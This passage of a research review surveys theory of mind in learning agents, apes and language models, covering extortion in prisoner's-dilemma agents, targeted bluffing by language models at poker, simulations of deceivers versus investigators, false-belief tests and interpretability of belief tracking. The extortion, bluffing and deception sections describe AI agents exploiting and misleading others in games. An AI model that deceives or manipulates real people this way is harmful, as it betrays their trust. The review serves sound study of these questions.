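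The researchers trained agents with advantage actor-critic, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with a method of their own that includes a prediction loss. In their own method, a network learns to predict the next move, outcome and reward, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours moves that turn out well in the simulation. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods, so the result doesn't depend on the prediction loss.

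Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as the last in a series of causal steps, and they tested each step separately. They first trained an agent against only the random strategies. When it met a particular strategy, it moved within a single game towards the best response, the policy that earns the most against that opponent. This is in-context learning, because the agent adapts to what has happened so far in the game while the network's weights stay fixed. Training against varied opponents made this ability useful, much as training with varied partners did for the cook who could give orders.

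An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion, which means playing so that the opponent's best response is to cooperate while most of the benefit goes to the extorter. Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.8 after a round in which both players cooperated, 0.5 after it defected and the opponent cooperated, 0.3 after it cooperated and the opponent defected, and never after both defected. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are:

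| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's payoff | Extorter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time, at random | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Always | 0.43 | 1.29 |

The extorter earns three times as much as its opponent, but the opponent still does best by always cooperating. An opponent that adapts to raise its own payoff will therefore end up in the bottom row, while one that always defects can't be extorted.

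To test this link, Weis and colleagues froze the agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share. It averaged about 0.9 points a round when trained with the researchers' method and about 1.25 with actor-critic, which is more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation.

They then paired two extorters. Two players who both stick to the example strategy above will eventually defect in the same round, and neither will cooperate again. But each strategy rewards the other player for cooperating, so either player can raise its own payoff by cooperating more. The trained extorters pushed each other towards cooperation within a game, and further training strengthened this tendency. The effect of further training was less reliable with actor-critic, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and later collapsed into mutual defection.

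In the mixed population, the random strategies kept the agents adapting, and the other learners exploited that adaptation. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected when the opponent turned out to be a random strategy that didn't reward cooperation the way tit-for-tat does.

### Why the agents needed to find out for themselves

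Weis and colleagues removed the need for inference in two ways, and both times the agents ended in mutual defection. In one experiment, the agent received the five numbers of any fixed opponent at the start of the game, or a signal that the opponent was another learner. These agents had more information than the ones that learned to cooperate, but they didn't need to adapt during the game, so other learners had no adaptation to exploit. Without extortion, the agents did not push each other towards cooperation. Cooperation therefore did not come from having an accurate description of the opponent.

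In the other experiment, agents trained only against another learner. For agents using their own method, the researchers also replaced the early practice data, which came from games between random strategies, with random moves. The actor-critic agents had no such practice data, so the lack of other opponents is the more likely cause in their case.

These agents infer strategies, but the experiments don't show that they model goals. The random strategies have no goals, since each is just five numbers, and the learners are all trained to maximize their own payoff. The first condition for a task to reward a goal model is that others' goals vary in a way the agent needs to detect, and these tasks don't meet it. The agent only needs to learn how its opponent reacts.

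The cooperation also came entirely from self-interest. The agents used what they learned about opponents to exploit the ones they could, and they cooperated with each other because it brought them more reward than the alternatives they had found.

Earlier methods produced cooperation between self-interested agents by building in assumptions about how opponents learn. In some, an agent calculates how its own behaviour will change the opponent's next learning update. It must assume a learning rule for the opponent, and that assumption becomes inconsistent if the opponent makes the same calculation. Other methods divide the population into naive learners, which update often, and slower learners, which watch several of those updates and learn to steer them. Weis and colleagues' agents fill both roles, because they adapt quickly within each game and learn slowly across games.

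Another route is to build theory of mind into the agent. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that infers what others are like and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. In their evolutionary simulations, this agent led cooperation to emerge. The agents do reason about what others want, but the designers supplied both the inference and the rule for acting on it, so the simulations show only that such an agent can succeed once it exists. Qi and Vul's tournaments between hand-built players have the same limit.

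### Poker and the value of being unreadable

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players see every move, so very little is hidden, whereas poker players hide their cards and can profit from each other's mistaken beliefs.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and you bet 100 more with a hopeless hand. You gain 100 if your only opponent folds and lose 100 if she calls. The bluff gains 40 chips on average against someone who folds 70% of the time and loses 40 against someone who folds 30% of the time. If you are equally likely to face either and can't tell which, bluffing gains nothing on average. If you can tell, you bluff only against the one who folds more often and gain 20 chips a hand on average.

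Knowing an opponent's habits doesn't help you if she folds exactly half the time. Teammates, by contrast, each do better when the others can anticipate them. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* describes the same difference in animals, where individuals whose interests conflict strongly may try to increase others' uncertainty, for example by disinformation.

Poker players can usually tell from the rules what their opponents want, because everyone is trying to win chips and, in a two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, it helps to know an opponent's habits, beliefs and hidden cards. Inferring the opponent's goals helps only when players want different things, as when one would rather embarrass a rival than win the most money.

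### Language models at the poker table

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, play 100 hands of Texas Hold'em against each other. They varied whether each copy could keep a file of notes between hands and whether it received advice on poker strategy, and they ran five sessions for each of the four combinations.

Another copy of the same model rated the notes on a scale from 0 to 5:

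- Level 0: nothing about any particular opponent.
- Level 1: a frequency, such as how often someone folds.
- Level 2: a trait, such as "aggressive player".
- Level 3: a conditional prediction, such as what an opponent's check after an earlier bet implies about her hand.
- Level 4: a plan based on the description of the opponent.
- Level 5: a claim about how the opponent sees the note-taker.

Lin and Hou also counted targeted bluffs, which an agent makes because it expects that particular opponent to fold. They compared the agents' opening decisions in each hand with a chart for cautious play.

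| Notes | Strategy advice | Average highest level | Hands with a targeted bluff | Opening decisions that match the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 18.2% | 67% |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 11.6% | 68% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0% | 79% |
| No | No | 0 | 0% | 78% |

The paper also reports that individual agents with notes often reached level 5. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind, and that this behaviour emerges without prompting.

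The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The raters scored agents' notes, but the instructions forbade the other agents to write any, so those agents could hardly score above 0. The count of targeted bluffs has a similar problem, because it depends on knowing why an agent bluffed. The instructions for agents without strategy advice also told them to track their opponents, which is much of what the scale measures.

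The agents' play is better evidence than their notes. After first describing an opponent, agents changed their betting about twice as much as agents without notes did at arbitrary points, although one significance test did not confirm the difference. Agents with notes also departed more often from the cautious chart. Lin and Hou interpret the departures as exploiting particular opponents, but acknowledge that good three-player poker is looser than the chart, so some of the departures may have been better play in general.

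The descriptions weren't very accurate. Lin and Hou could check 56 of them, and 55.4% of those were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, a rate not distinguishable from guessing. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about opponents who differed more. Since all the players were copies of one model, there may have been few lasting differences to find.

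The model's weights did not change during the experiment, so whatever ability it had to describe opponents came from earlier training. The notes let it accumulate evidence about them. It mostly recorded habits, such as one opponent's tendency to fold to aggression late in a hand. This is the same kind of information that Weis and colleagues' agents needed, expressed in words.

### Deception as a pressure for deeper reasoning

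Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, define deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. A deceiver therefore has to consider what the target believes. A target who wants to resist has to consider what the deceiver is trying to make her believe, and the deceiver can then take her suspicion into account.

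*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind (2023)* simulates this escalation in evolving populations. Some agents deceive, others investigate deception, and agents of both kinds can differ in their level of theory of mind. Investigators dominate deceivers only if they reason one level higher, so each side's advance puts pressure on the other.

A simpler model shows why the pressure may not last. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) uses a game with deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, who tell the truth but give up some of their payoff to check what others say. At one setting of the game, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator because it doesn't give up payoff to check. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the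 population cycles. Investigators do well when deceivers are common, but once deceivers become rare, investigators lose out to truth-tellers, whom new deceivers can then exploit.

Song and colleagues added agents that never changed strategy. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, permanent truth-tellers made deception more common. When they made up 13% of the population, about 85% of the other agents were deceivers. Permanent investigators had the opposite effect. When they made up 29% of the population, about 66% of the other agents told the truth. Investigators in this game check others through an action that reduces their own payoff, not by modelling other minds, so the result concerns when checking is worth that reduction.

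The agents' goals also make a difference. Song and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which deception was stable only if agents cared about doing better than others, and not just about their own payoffs.

### When deeper reasoning stops paying

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked how much recursive reasoning ("I think that you think that I think") evolution should favour. They simulated players with five levels of it.

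A level-0 player uses the opponent's past choices to estimate how likely she is to make each choice next. A level-1 player assumes that she is facing a level-0 player and works out what that player expects. In hide and seek, for example, a level-0 seeker looks on the left if the hider has mostly hidden there, and a level-1 hider foresees this and hides on the right. Players at level 2 and above must also work out the opponent's level, but they always assume that it is lower than their own.

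The players met repeatedly in two games. Hide and seek is pure competition, because one player wins whatever the other loses. In "battle of the sexes", each player prefers one of two options, but both do best when they choose the same one. Players benefit from accurate prediction in both games, so the comparison is not between a game that needs prediction and one that doesn't.

In hide and seek, players beat lower-level opponents and lost to higher-level ones. Selection removed level 0 first, then level 1, and so on, until only level 4 remained. Level 4 was the deepest reasoning the researchers included, so the simulation shows no natural stopping point for deeper reasoning under pure competition. However, a player's advantage over a weaker opponent shrank as the gap between their levels grew, because a more sophisticated player has more to infer from the same moves. Devaine and colleagues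 therefore find that greater sophistication can limit how well a player exploits weaker opponents, without assuming that a larger brain uses more energy.

Coordination gave a different result. Two level-0 players or two level-1 players did badly together, like people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction, while pairs with different levels did well. Two level-2 players also did well, because one came to believe its partner was level 0 and the other believed its partner was level 1, so they behaved like an unequal pair. Going above level 2 brought no advantage, and the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2.

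When players played both games, this mixture won as long as coordination made up a large enough share of their encounters. The longer the games lasted, the smaller that share needed to be. Adding players who learned only from reward, or who followed the standard game-theoretic solution, changed the outcome only in short games. The result roughly matches experiments on human strategic reasoning cited by Devaine and colleagues, in which about 20% of people reason at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and fewer at higher levels.

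*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studies the centipede game, in which two players take turns either claiming the larger share of a pot or letting it grow. A first player who reasons perfectly backwards from the end claims her share at once, so unlimited depth of reasoning leaves both players with little. In the simulations, players with limited reasoning flourished, provided they sometimes made mistakes in that reasoning.

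Devaine and colleagues' players are given the payoffs, so they don't have to discover what the other wants. They infer the opponent's beliefs and way of learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, players at every level of reasoning chose to defect. The apparent inconsistency with Weis and colleagues' result comes from how the two kinds of player choose. Devaine and colleagues' players predict the opponent's next move and pick the action with the highest expected payoff in that round, which is always defection. Weis and colleagues trained their agents on the total payoff over many rounds, so an agent could gain by changing what its opponent did later.

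The prisoner's dilemma can still favour more cognition. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson evolved neural networks that played this game and a related one. They found that selection favoured greater cognitive ability, and that intelligent strategies selected for still more intelligence. This arms race arose from dilemmas about cooperation, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly align, so the contrast between competition and cooperation is less sharp than it appears from Devaine and colleagues' two games.

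### Competing apes and cooperating people

Much of the evidence that chimpanzees understand others comes from contests over food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* describes the best-known experiment. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across a space with two pieces of food, one of which only the subordinate could see. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece and set off for it even before the dominant moved.

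Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments to replicate the finding and test other explanations of it. Their subordinates also obtained more hidden than visible food. But this could happen just because the dominant takes the piece it can see, leaving the hidden one, so the subordinate's first choice of which piece to approach is more informative.

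Hare and Tomasello (2004) compared competition and cooperation more directly in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, and found in four experiments that chimpanzees did better when competing. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) describes one kind of task in which chimpanzees found hidden food when a competitor reached for the right cup, but not when a helper pointed to it.

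Grueneisen and colleagues point out that competition is not the only difference between the two tasks. To understand a competitor, a chimpanzee need only assume that the other wants the food as much as she does, but to understand helpful pointing, she has to attribute an intention to help, which chimpanzees seldom have reason to expect. The researchers therefore designed a task in which the partner had the same goal in both the cooperative and competitive versions. One ape chose part of an apparatus, and a second ape, whose view was partly blocked, tried to choose the same part. In the cooperative version, the first ape earned food if the choices matched, so it was better off choosing in plain view. In the competitive version, it earned food if they differed, so it was better off choosing out of sight.

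| | Correct when cooperating | Correct when competing |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 68% | 44% |
| Four-year-old children | 53% | 71% |

Chance was 50%. The 12 apes did better when cooperating, and the children did better when competing. Both results surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the children would do well in both versions. Grueneisen and colleagues don't conclude that apes are generally better at cooperation, since the apes may have understood that version more easily. But the result counts against the view that apes can consider what others see only when they compete.

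Knowing what a competitor sees is also different from knowing what it wants. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether chimpanzees model a competitor's goals. On a touchscreen, 15 chimpanzees chased virtual prey for real food. They saw that a virtual gorilla always chased dogs and ignored rabbits, that a virtual elephant did the opposite, and that both were too fast to beat. When a dog and a rabbit then appeared together with one of these competitors, a chimpanzee could avoid losing by chasing the animal that the competitor didn't want.

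The chimpanzees chose no better than chance or than in a control condition where they knew nothing about the competitors' preferences. The virtual setting may explain the failure, although some chimpanzees called out or banged on the screen when a competitor took their prey. Rapport Munro and colleagues report mixed results from other studies. In one, chimpanzees used two people's known food preferences to choose between them, but in another, four species of ape failed to allow for a competitor's preferences. Contests over a single kind of food would give an animal little practice at tracking preferences, since every competitor wants the same thing.

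*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) proposes that humans came to depend on finding food together, and that their distinctive forms of thought and communication developed from this collaboration. Partners who hunt or gather together must coordinate roles and share information, and they do better if they can avoid cheats. On this view, competition may explain the social intelligence of other primates but not what is special about humans.

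*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that monkeys and apes also live in societies based on cooperation, particularly for protection against predators. It also criticises the proposal for giving humans a separate explanation when a more general one might do.

Experiments with living people offer limited help. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) found that young preschoolers and adults were both better at giving someone a false belief when this served cooperation than when it served competition. Grueneisen and colleagues found the opposite pattern among four-year-olds in a task about visibility. Even a consistent advantage could reflect what people have practised during their lives rather than what selection favoured in their ancestors. Devaine and colleagues suggest comparing species. If their account is right, how deeply a species reasons about others should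 depend on how much of its social life is cooperative and how long individuals have to learn about each other.

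## Language models tracking what characters believe and want

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model reads existing text and learns to predict each next word, with no partner, rival or reward. Like the networks trained to predict other agents, it is trained on a prediction loss. Much of the text is about people, and what people say or do next depends on what they want and believe, so a model that can infer their wants and beliefs should predict better.

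*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses a story in which David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The first four rows below continue this story. The last two rows leave out what David wants and give a clue instead.

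| How the text goes on | Likely next word | What the model needs to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The wine is now in the … | fridge | Where the wine is |
| David thinks the wine is in the … | garage | What David has seen |
| David goes to get the wine from the … | garage | What David has seen, and that people act on their beliefs |
| Marta goes to get the wine from the … | fridge | That Marta knows where she put it |
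| The guests' glasses are empty, so David goes to the garage for the … | wine | What David wants, and where he thinks the wine is |
| David's bicycle has a flat tyre, so he goes to the garage for the … | pump | What David wants |

Suppose David sees Marta move the wine in half of all such stories. Tracking what he saw can then cut the loss on that word from 0.69 to nearly zero, as identifying the partner did in the onion example. But in a story of 100 words, this lowers the average loss by only 0.007 per word. Text prediction therefore rewards tracking characters' minds, but much less than it rewards grammar, which affects nearly every word. It also doesn't reward the model for David's success, since a correct prediction gives the same low loss whether or not he finds the wine.

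### An ability that appears late

Rivière and colleagues tested whether two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, could predict where a character would look for an object, repeating the test at many points during pretraining. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, performed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed to learn the task, but those with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) improved late in pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to report where the object was before it learned to predict where the character would look for it.

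These two models also relied on a superficial cue, the presence of a word such as "thinks". At the end of the main stage of pretraining, they beat chance on false beliefs only when the text contained such a word, and they did worse than chance on sentences like "David goes to get the wine from the". The 13-billion-parameter model even favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", although Marta had moved the wine herself. One likely reason is that writers seldom mention a belief unless it might be wrong, so "thinks" is a clue that the belief is false.

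In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same stories to 41 open models. In 14 of them, predictions depended reliably on what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. People also attributed false beliefs more readily after "thinks", by an amount within the range found in the models, so being swayed by that word is compatible with reasoning about minds. But no model's word probabilities fully accounted for how strongly people responded to what the character knew.

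### From early claims to current scores

The dispute over false-belief tests began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of test tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that under stricter controls GPT-4 performed like a child of six or seven. Kosinski's evaluation used 40 newly written tasks, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

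Tomer Ullman replied in the same year with small changes to the task that removed the false belief. In the original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief to her. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later finding that many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world, because a language model has never seen a transparent bag. This is at best a partial defence of the models, since working out what people believe requires knowing what they can see.

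In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a broad range of theory-of-mind tests, and GPT-4 did about as well as adults on many of them. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reported a similar result for nested beliefs, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks.

Simple false-belief tests are now too easy for the strongest models. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container where the character should believe the object is. Longer conversations are harder. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran part of FANToM, a 2023 test in which people join and leave a conversation. A model gets credit for a scenario only if it correctly answers every question about who knows what. GPT-5.5 scored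 67.4, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for people. In one answer, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that a man who joined late knew what the others had said before he arrived. Some of the remaining gap comes from flawed questions. In one scenario, a speaker greets Nina as Elena, and the official answer ignores the possibility that he has confused the two.

Nested beliefs remain difficult too, although older tests concealed this. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, consider the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is simply where the cake is. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 3 of the 120 questions with four levels depended on a different event at each level. You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that do, and published these results in October 2026:

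| Accuracy by number of levels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33% | 42.5% | 16% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14% |

People did no better in a small pilot, answering about 9% of questions correctly at levels four and five combined, but they couldn't reread the stories. The models in the table answered directly. On the half of the questions based on narratives, GPT-6 Sol got 42% right at level four when it reasoned step by step. It got 76% right when it only turned the story into a record of who saw what and an ordinary program looked up the answer. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from combining the perspectives rather than reading the story.

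A correct answer can also hide a mistake about what someone believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet wrongly state that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. The researchers asked models to list every relevant belief in 895 stories. The best model scored 61.63% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs. Another language model wrote the reference lists, using a procedure the researchers checked against human work, so some of the disagreement with those lists may be about which beliefs count as relevant.

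In all these tests, the model observes a situation without taking part in it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead had models play a version of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent and outperformed people.

### How a model looks up a belief

Scores alone can't show how a model reaches its answers. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found similar results in two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

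The model is a transformer, which keeps a separate internal state for every word and updates these states over many layers. Later words can retrieve information from the states of earlier ones. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model proceeds as follows:

1. It numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
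2. It copies the numbers of the character and container to the word for the drink. The state of "coffee" now links the second character, the second container and the second drink.
3. On reaching the question, it copies the numbers for Carla and the cup to the final position in the text. It then looks back for the drink with matching numbers and retrieves "second drink".
4. It looks back again for the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

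Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They suggest that prediction favours this method because a model processes a story before it has access to what comes next. It can label the information and find it when needed, rather than work out the answer to every possible question in advance.

The evidence comes from running the model on two stories and copying internal activity from one run into the other. In the clearest experiment, the original story's first drink was beer and its second was coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was its first drink, tea. Copying the activity at the final position after layer 56 into the original run changed the answer to tea in all 80 cases. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both stories. At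 that stage, the model must hold something like "first drink" rather than the word "tea".

Another experiment tested the labels on the drinks. The researchers exchanged the model's activity at the two drink words, using a story with the same characters, containers and drinks but with its two sentences in the opposite order. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer beer instead of coffee, as it should if the labels had changed places. To find where the labels came from, the researchers altered the activity at the characters and containers while holding it fixed at the drink words. This changed the answer in the same way in layers 20 to 34.

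If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer about what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model appears to label the sentence about observing, then use that label at later words to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying the model's activity from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't. Copying it at the sentence about observing was enough to change the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying it at the question and answer words was enough after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked alone but both together did, as expected if the model was matching two copies of a label. The retrieved information is probably Carla's number, but stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

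These experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they explain its successes rather than its failures. The models had also received further training after pretraining. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied models that had only been pretrained. When a story says that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, one part of these models' internal activity holds a colour. Another part, when the model processes the question, selects between Anna's belief and reality. Altering the stored colour changed answers about belief and answers about reality by similar amounts. Altering the selector made the model switch between the two colours.

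Most of this machinery is therefore not specific to minds. It stores facts, links them to people and things, and retrieves the one needed to answer a question. It could presumably store a stated goal, such as David's wish to put out the wine, in the same way. But neither study examined goals, and a model would have to infer an unstated goal from what someone does.

### Inferring a goal from part of a plan

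Researchers test language models on characters' goals less often than on their beliefs. *Jev-ToM* (2026) pools test items from several sources, with 4,178 on beliefs and 1,309 on goals, desires and intentions combined. There is also less evidence about goals from models' internal activity. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) fed internal activity from a model reading a negotiation into a second copy of the model, which then had to state what each side wanted. With two small models, the second copy was right at most 41% of the time.

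*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The model receives the rules of a small world, its starting state, a list of possible goals and an agent's actions in order, with some left out. It gives each goal a probability and returns the most likely one, or several if they tie. The four worlds involve stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck and operating dockside robots. The list averages two goals in the campus world and about 20 in the blocks world.

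The researchers compared four language models with a method from automated planning based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, every plan to deliver a package must include loading it. The method favours the goal for which the largest share of landmarks has been observed. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the returned set of goals included the true goal.

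| Share of actions seen | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The left-hand column overstates how well the language models did, because returning more goals makes it easier to include the right one. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS returned 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method returned 1.3. After adjusting for this, the landmark method was ahead, with a precision of 39.4% against 27.6% for GPT-OSS. With all the actions, GPT-OSS was slightly ahead, at 94.2% against 89.1%. Qwen often returned no answer, so its scores are a poor measure of its ability to infer goals.

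Gusmão and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's results are flat because it starts with background knowledge of which goals are plausible in a familiar kind of world and fails to revise its expectations as evidence accumulates. They cite its perfect accuracy on the campus as a case where this knowledge was enough. But when shown 10% of the actions, GPT-4o returned an average of 1.9 of the two possible campus goals, so it was almost certain to include the right one. Everyday knowledge also gives little reason to prefer one stack of lettered blocks to another. GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal on the list, and its explanations often contradicted its scores, so some of its flat performance may reflect careless scoring rather than strong expectations. Replacing the familiar names with meaningless ones would help distinguish these explanations. Gusmão and colleagues did not try this, though they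 cite earlier work in which such renaming made language models much worse at planning.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4. It also wrote about six to nine times as much text per problem, so the difference may come from how much each model reasoned before answering. GPT-OSS usually worked out the state of the world after the observed actions and chose the goal that best matched it. This can fail when the agent is halfway through its plan, because an intermediate arrangement of blocks may look like a different goal. Inverse planning allows for unfinished plans, and it also uses the options the agent passed up as evidence, such as the gap in the wall. GPT-5.4 sometimes treated the actions as part of an unfinished plan, which is closer to inverse planning, but it often settled on one goal too early.

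Another option is to give a language model the inverse planning procedure explicitly. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) did this for scenes in which someone searches an apartment. The combined system inferred goals more accurately than the other text-based models it was compared with.

### Learned inference or pattern completion

Language models may have learned to make inferences about agents, or they may complete familiar patterns of words and succeed when a question resembles their training text. The errors with "thinks" and with transparent bags support the second explanation. So do the results on FANToM, where models answer some questions about a conversation correctly and others wrongly, even though all of them depend on the same facts about who heard what.

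The lookback experiments rule out the simplest version of pattern completion. A model that had only memorised likely answers would not be expected to output "beer" when neither story called for it, but a model that follows labels should. Theory of mind also requires predicting what Carla will do, as well as finding what a story links to her, and Steele and colleagues expressly leave such predictions out of their tests. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that tests should look for a consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour. They conclude that GPT-4o falls short, though much stronger models have since replaced it. A model may also fail to act on a correct inference. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model correctly infers that its negotiating partner wants firewood and then offers water.

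The evidence suggests that language models learn a general procedure for tracking beliefs, but that it becomes unreliable when there are more perspectives to track. Text prediction alone can produce a simple form of this procedure, since Steele and colleagues found it in models with no other training. The best evidence that models track goals is that GPT-OSS identified them more accurately as it saw more actions, in worlds for which it received no examples. This would be expected if it were inferring goals from the actions, but GPT-OSS had further training after pretraining, so its success can't be credited to text prediction alone.

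## Training language models on questions about other minds

After pretraining a language model, developers can train it further by rewarding correct answers. Typically, the model reads a short story, writes out some reasoning and answers a question, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. The model tries each question several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely.

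The reward depends only on the answer, so a model that works out what each character has seen gets the same reward as one that picks the right word by a simpler method. A task rewards modeling others' goals only if no simpler cue is enough to succeed, and here that depends on how the questions are written.

### Large gains on familiar tests

Three studies applied this training to models from the Qwen2.5 family with at most 7 billion parameters. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained five models on 3,200 questions. Most were in the style of Hi-ToM, where people move an object and leave the room one after another. These questions involved up to three levels of nested belief. The rest came from ExploreToM, a set of stories that a search program designed to be hard for language models.

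Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7B model on each of the seven combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. They held out OpenToM, which has longer stories, and some FANToM questions that ask for a list of names instead of a yes or no.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, audited eight datasets, then trained models on the four that passed. These included OpenToM and ToMATO, whose questions cover what people in a conversation believe, want, intend, know and feel. The table gives accuracy for 7B models before and after training by reward. For Lu and colleagues, it gives the accuracy of a variant built to handle long texts.

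| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM style (levels 0–3) and ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 40.7% | 84.5% |
| | | Hi-ToM style, level 4 only | 17.8% | 94.5% |
| | | ToMi (not in training) | 54.9% | 81.1% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM (levels 1–3) | Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| | | Hi-ToM, level 4 only | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| | | OpenToM (not in training) | 59.2% | 59.9% |
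| | FANToM yes/no questions | The same kind of question | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| | | FANToM lists | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4% | 89.1% |
| | | ToMATO (not in training) | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| | ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 94.3% |
| | | Hi-ToM (not in training) | 43.6% | 35.3% |

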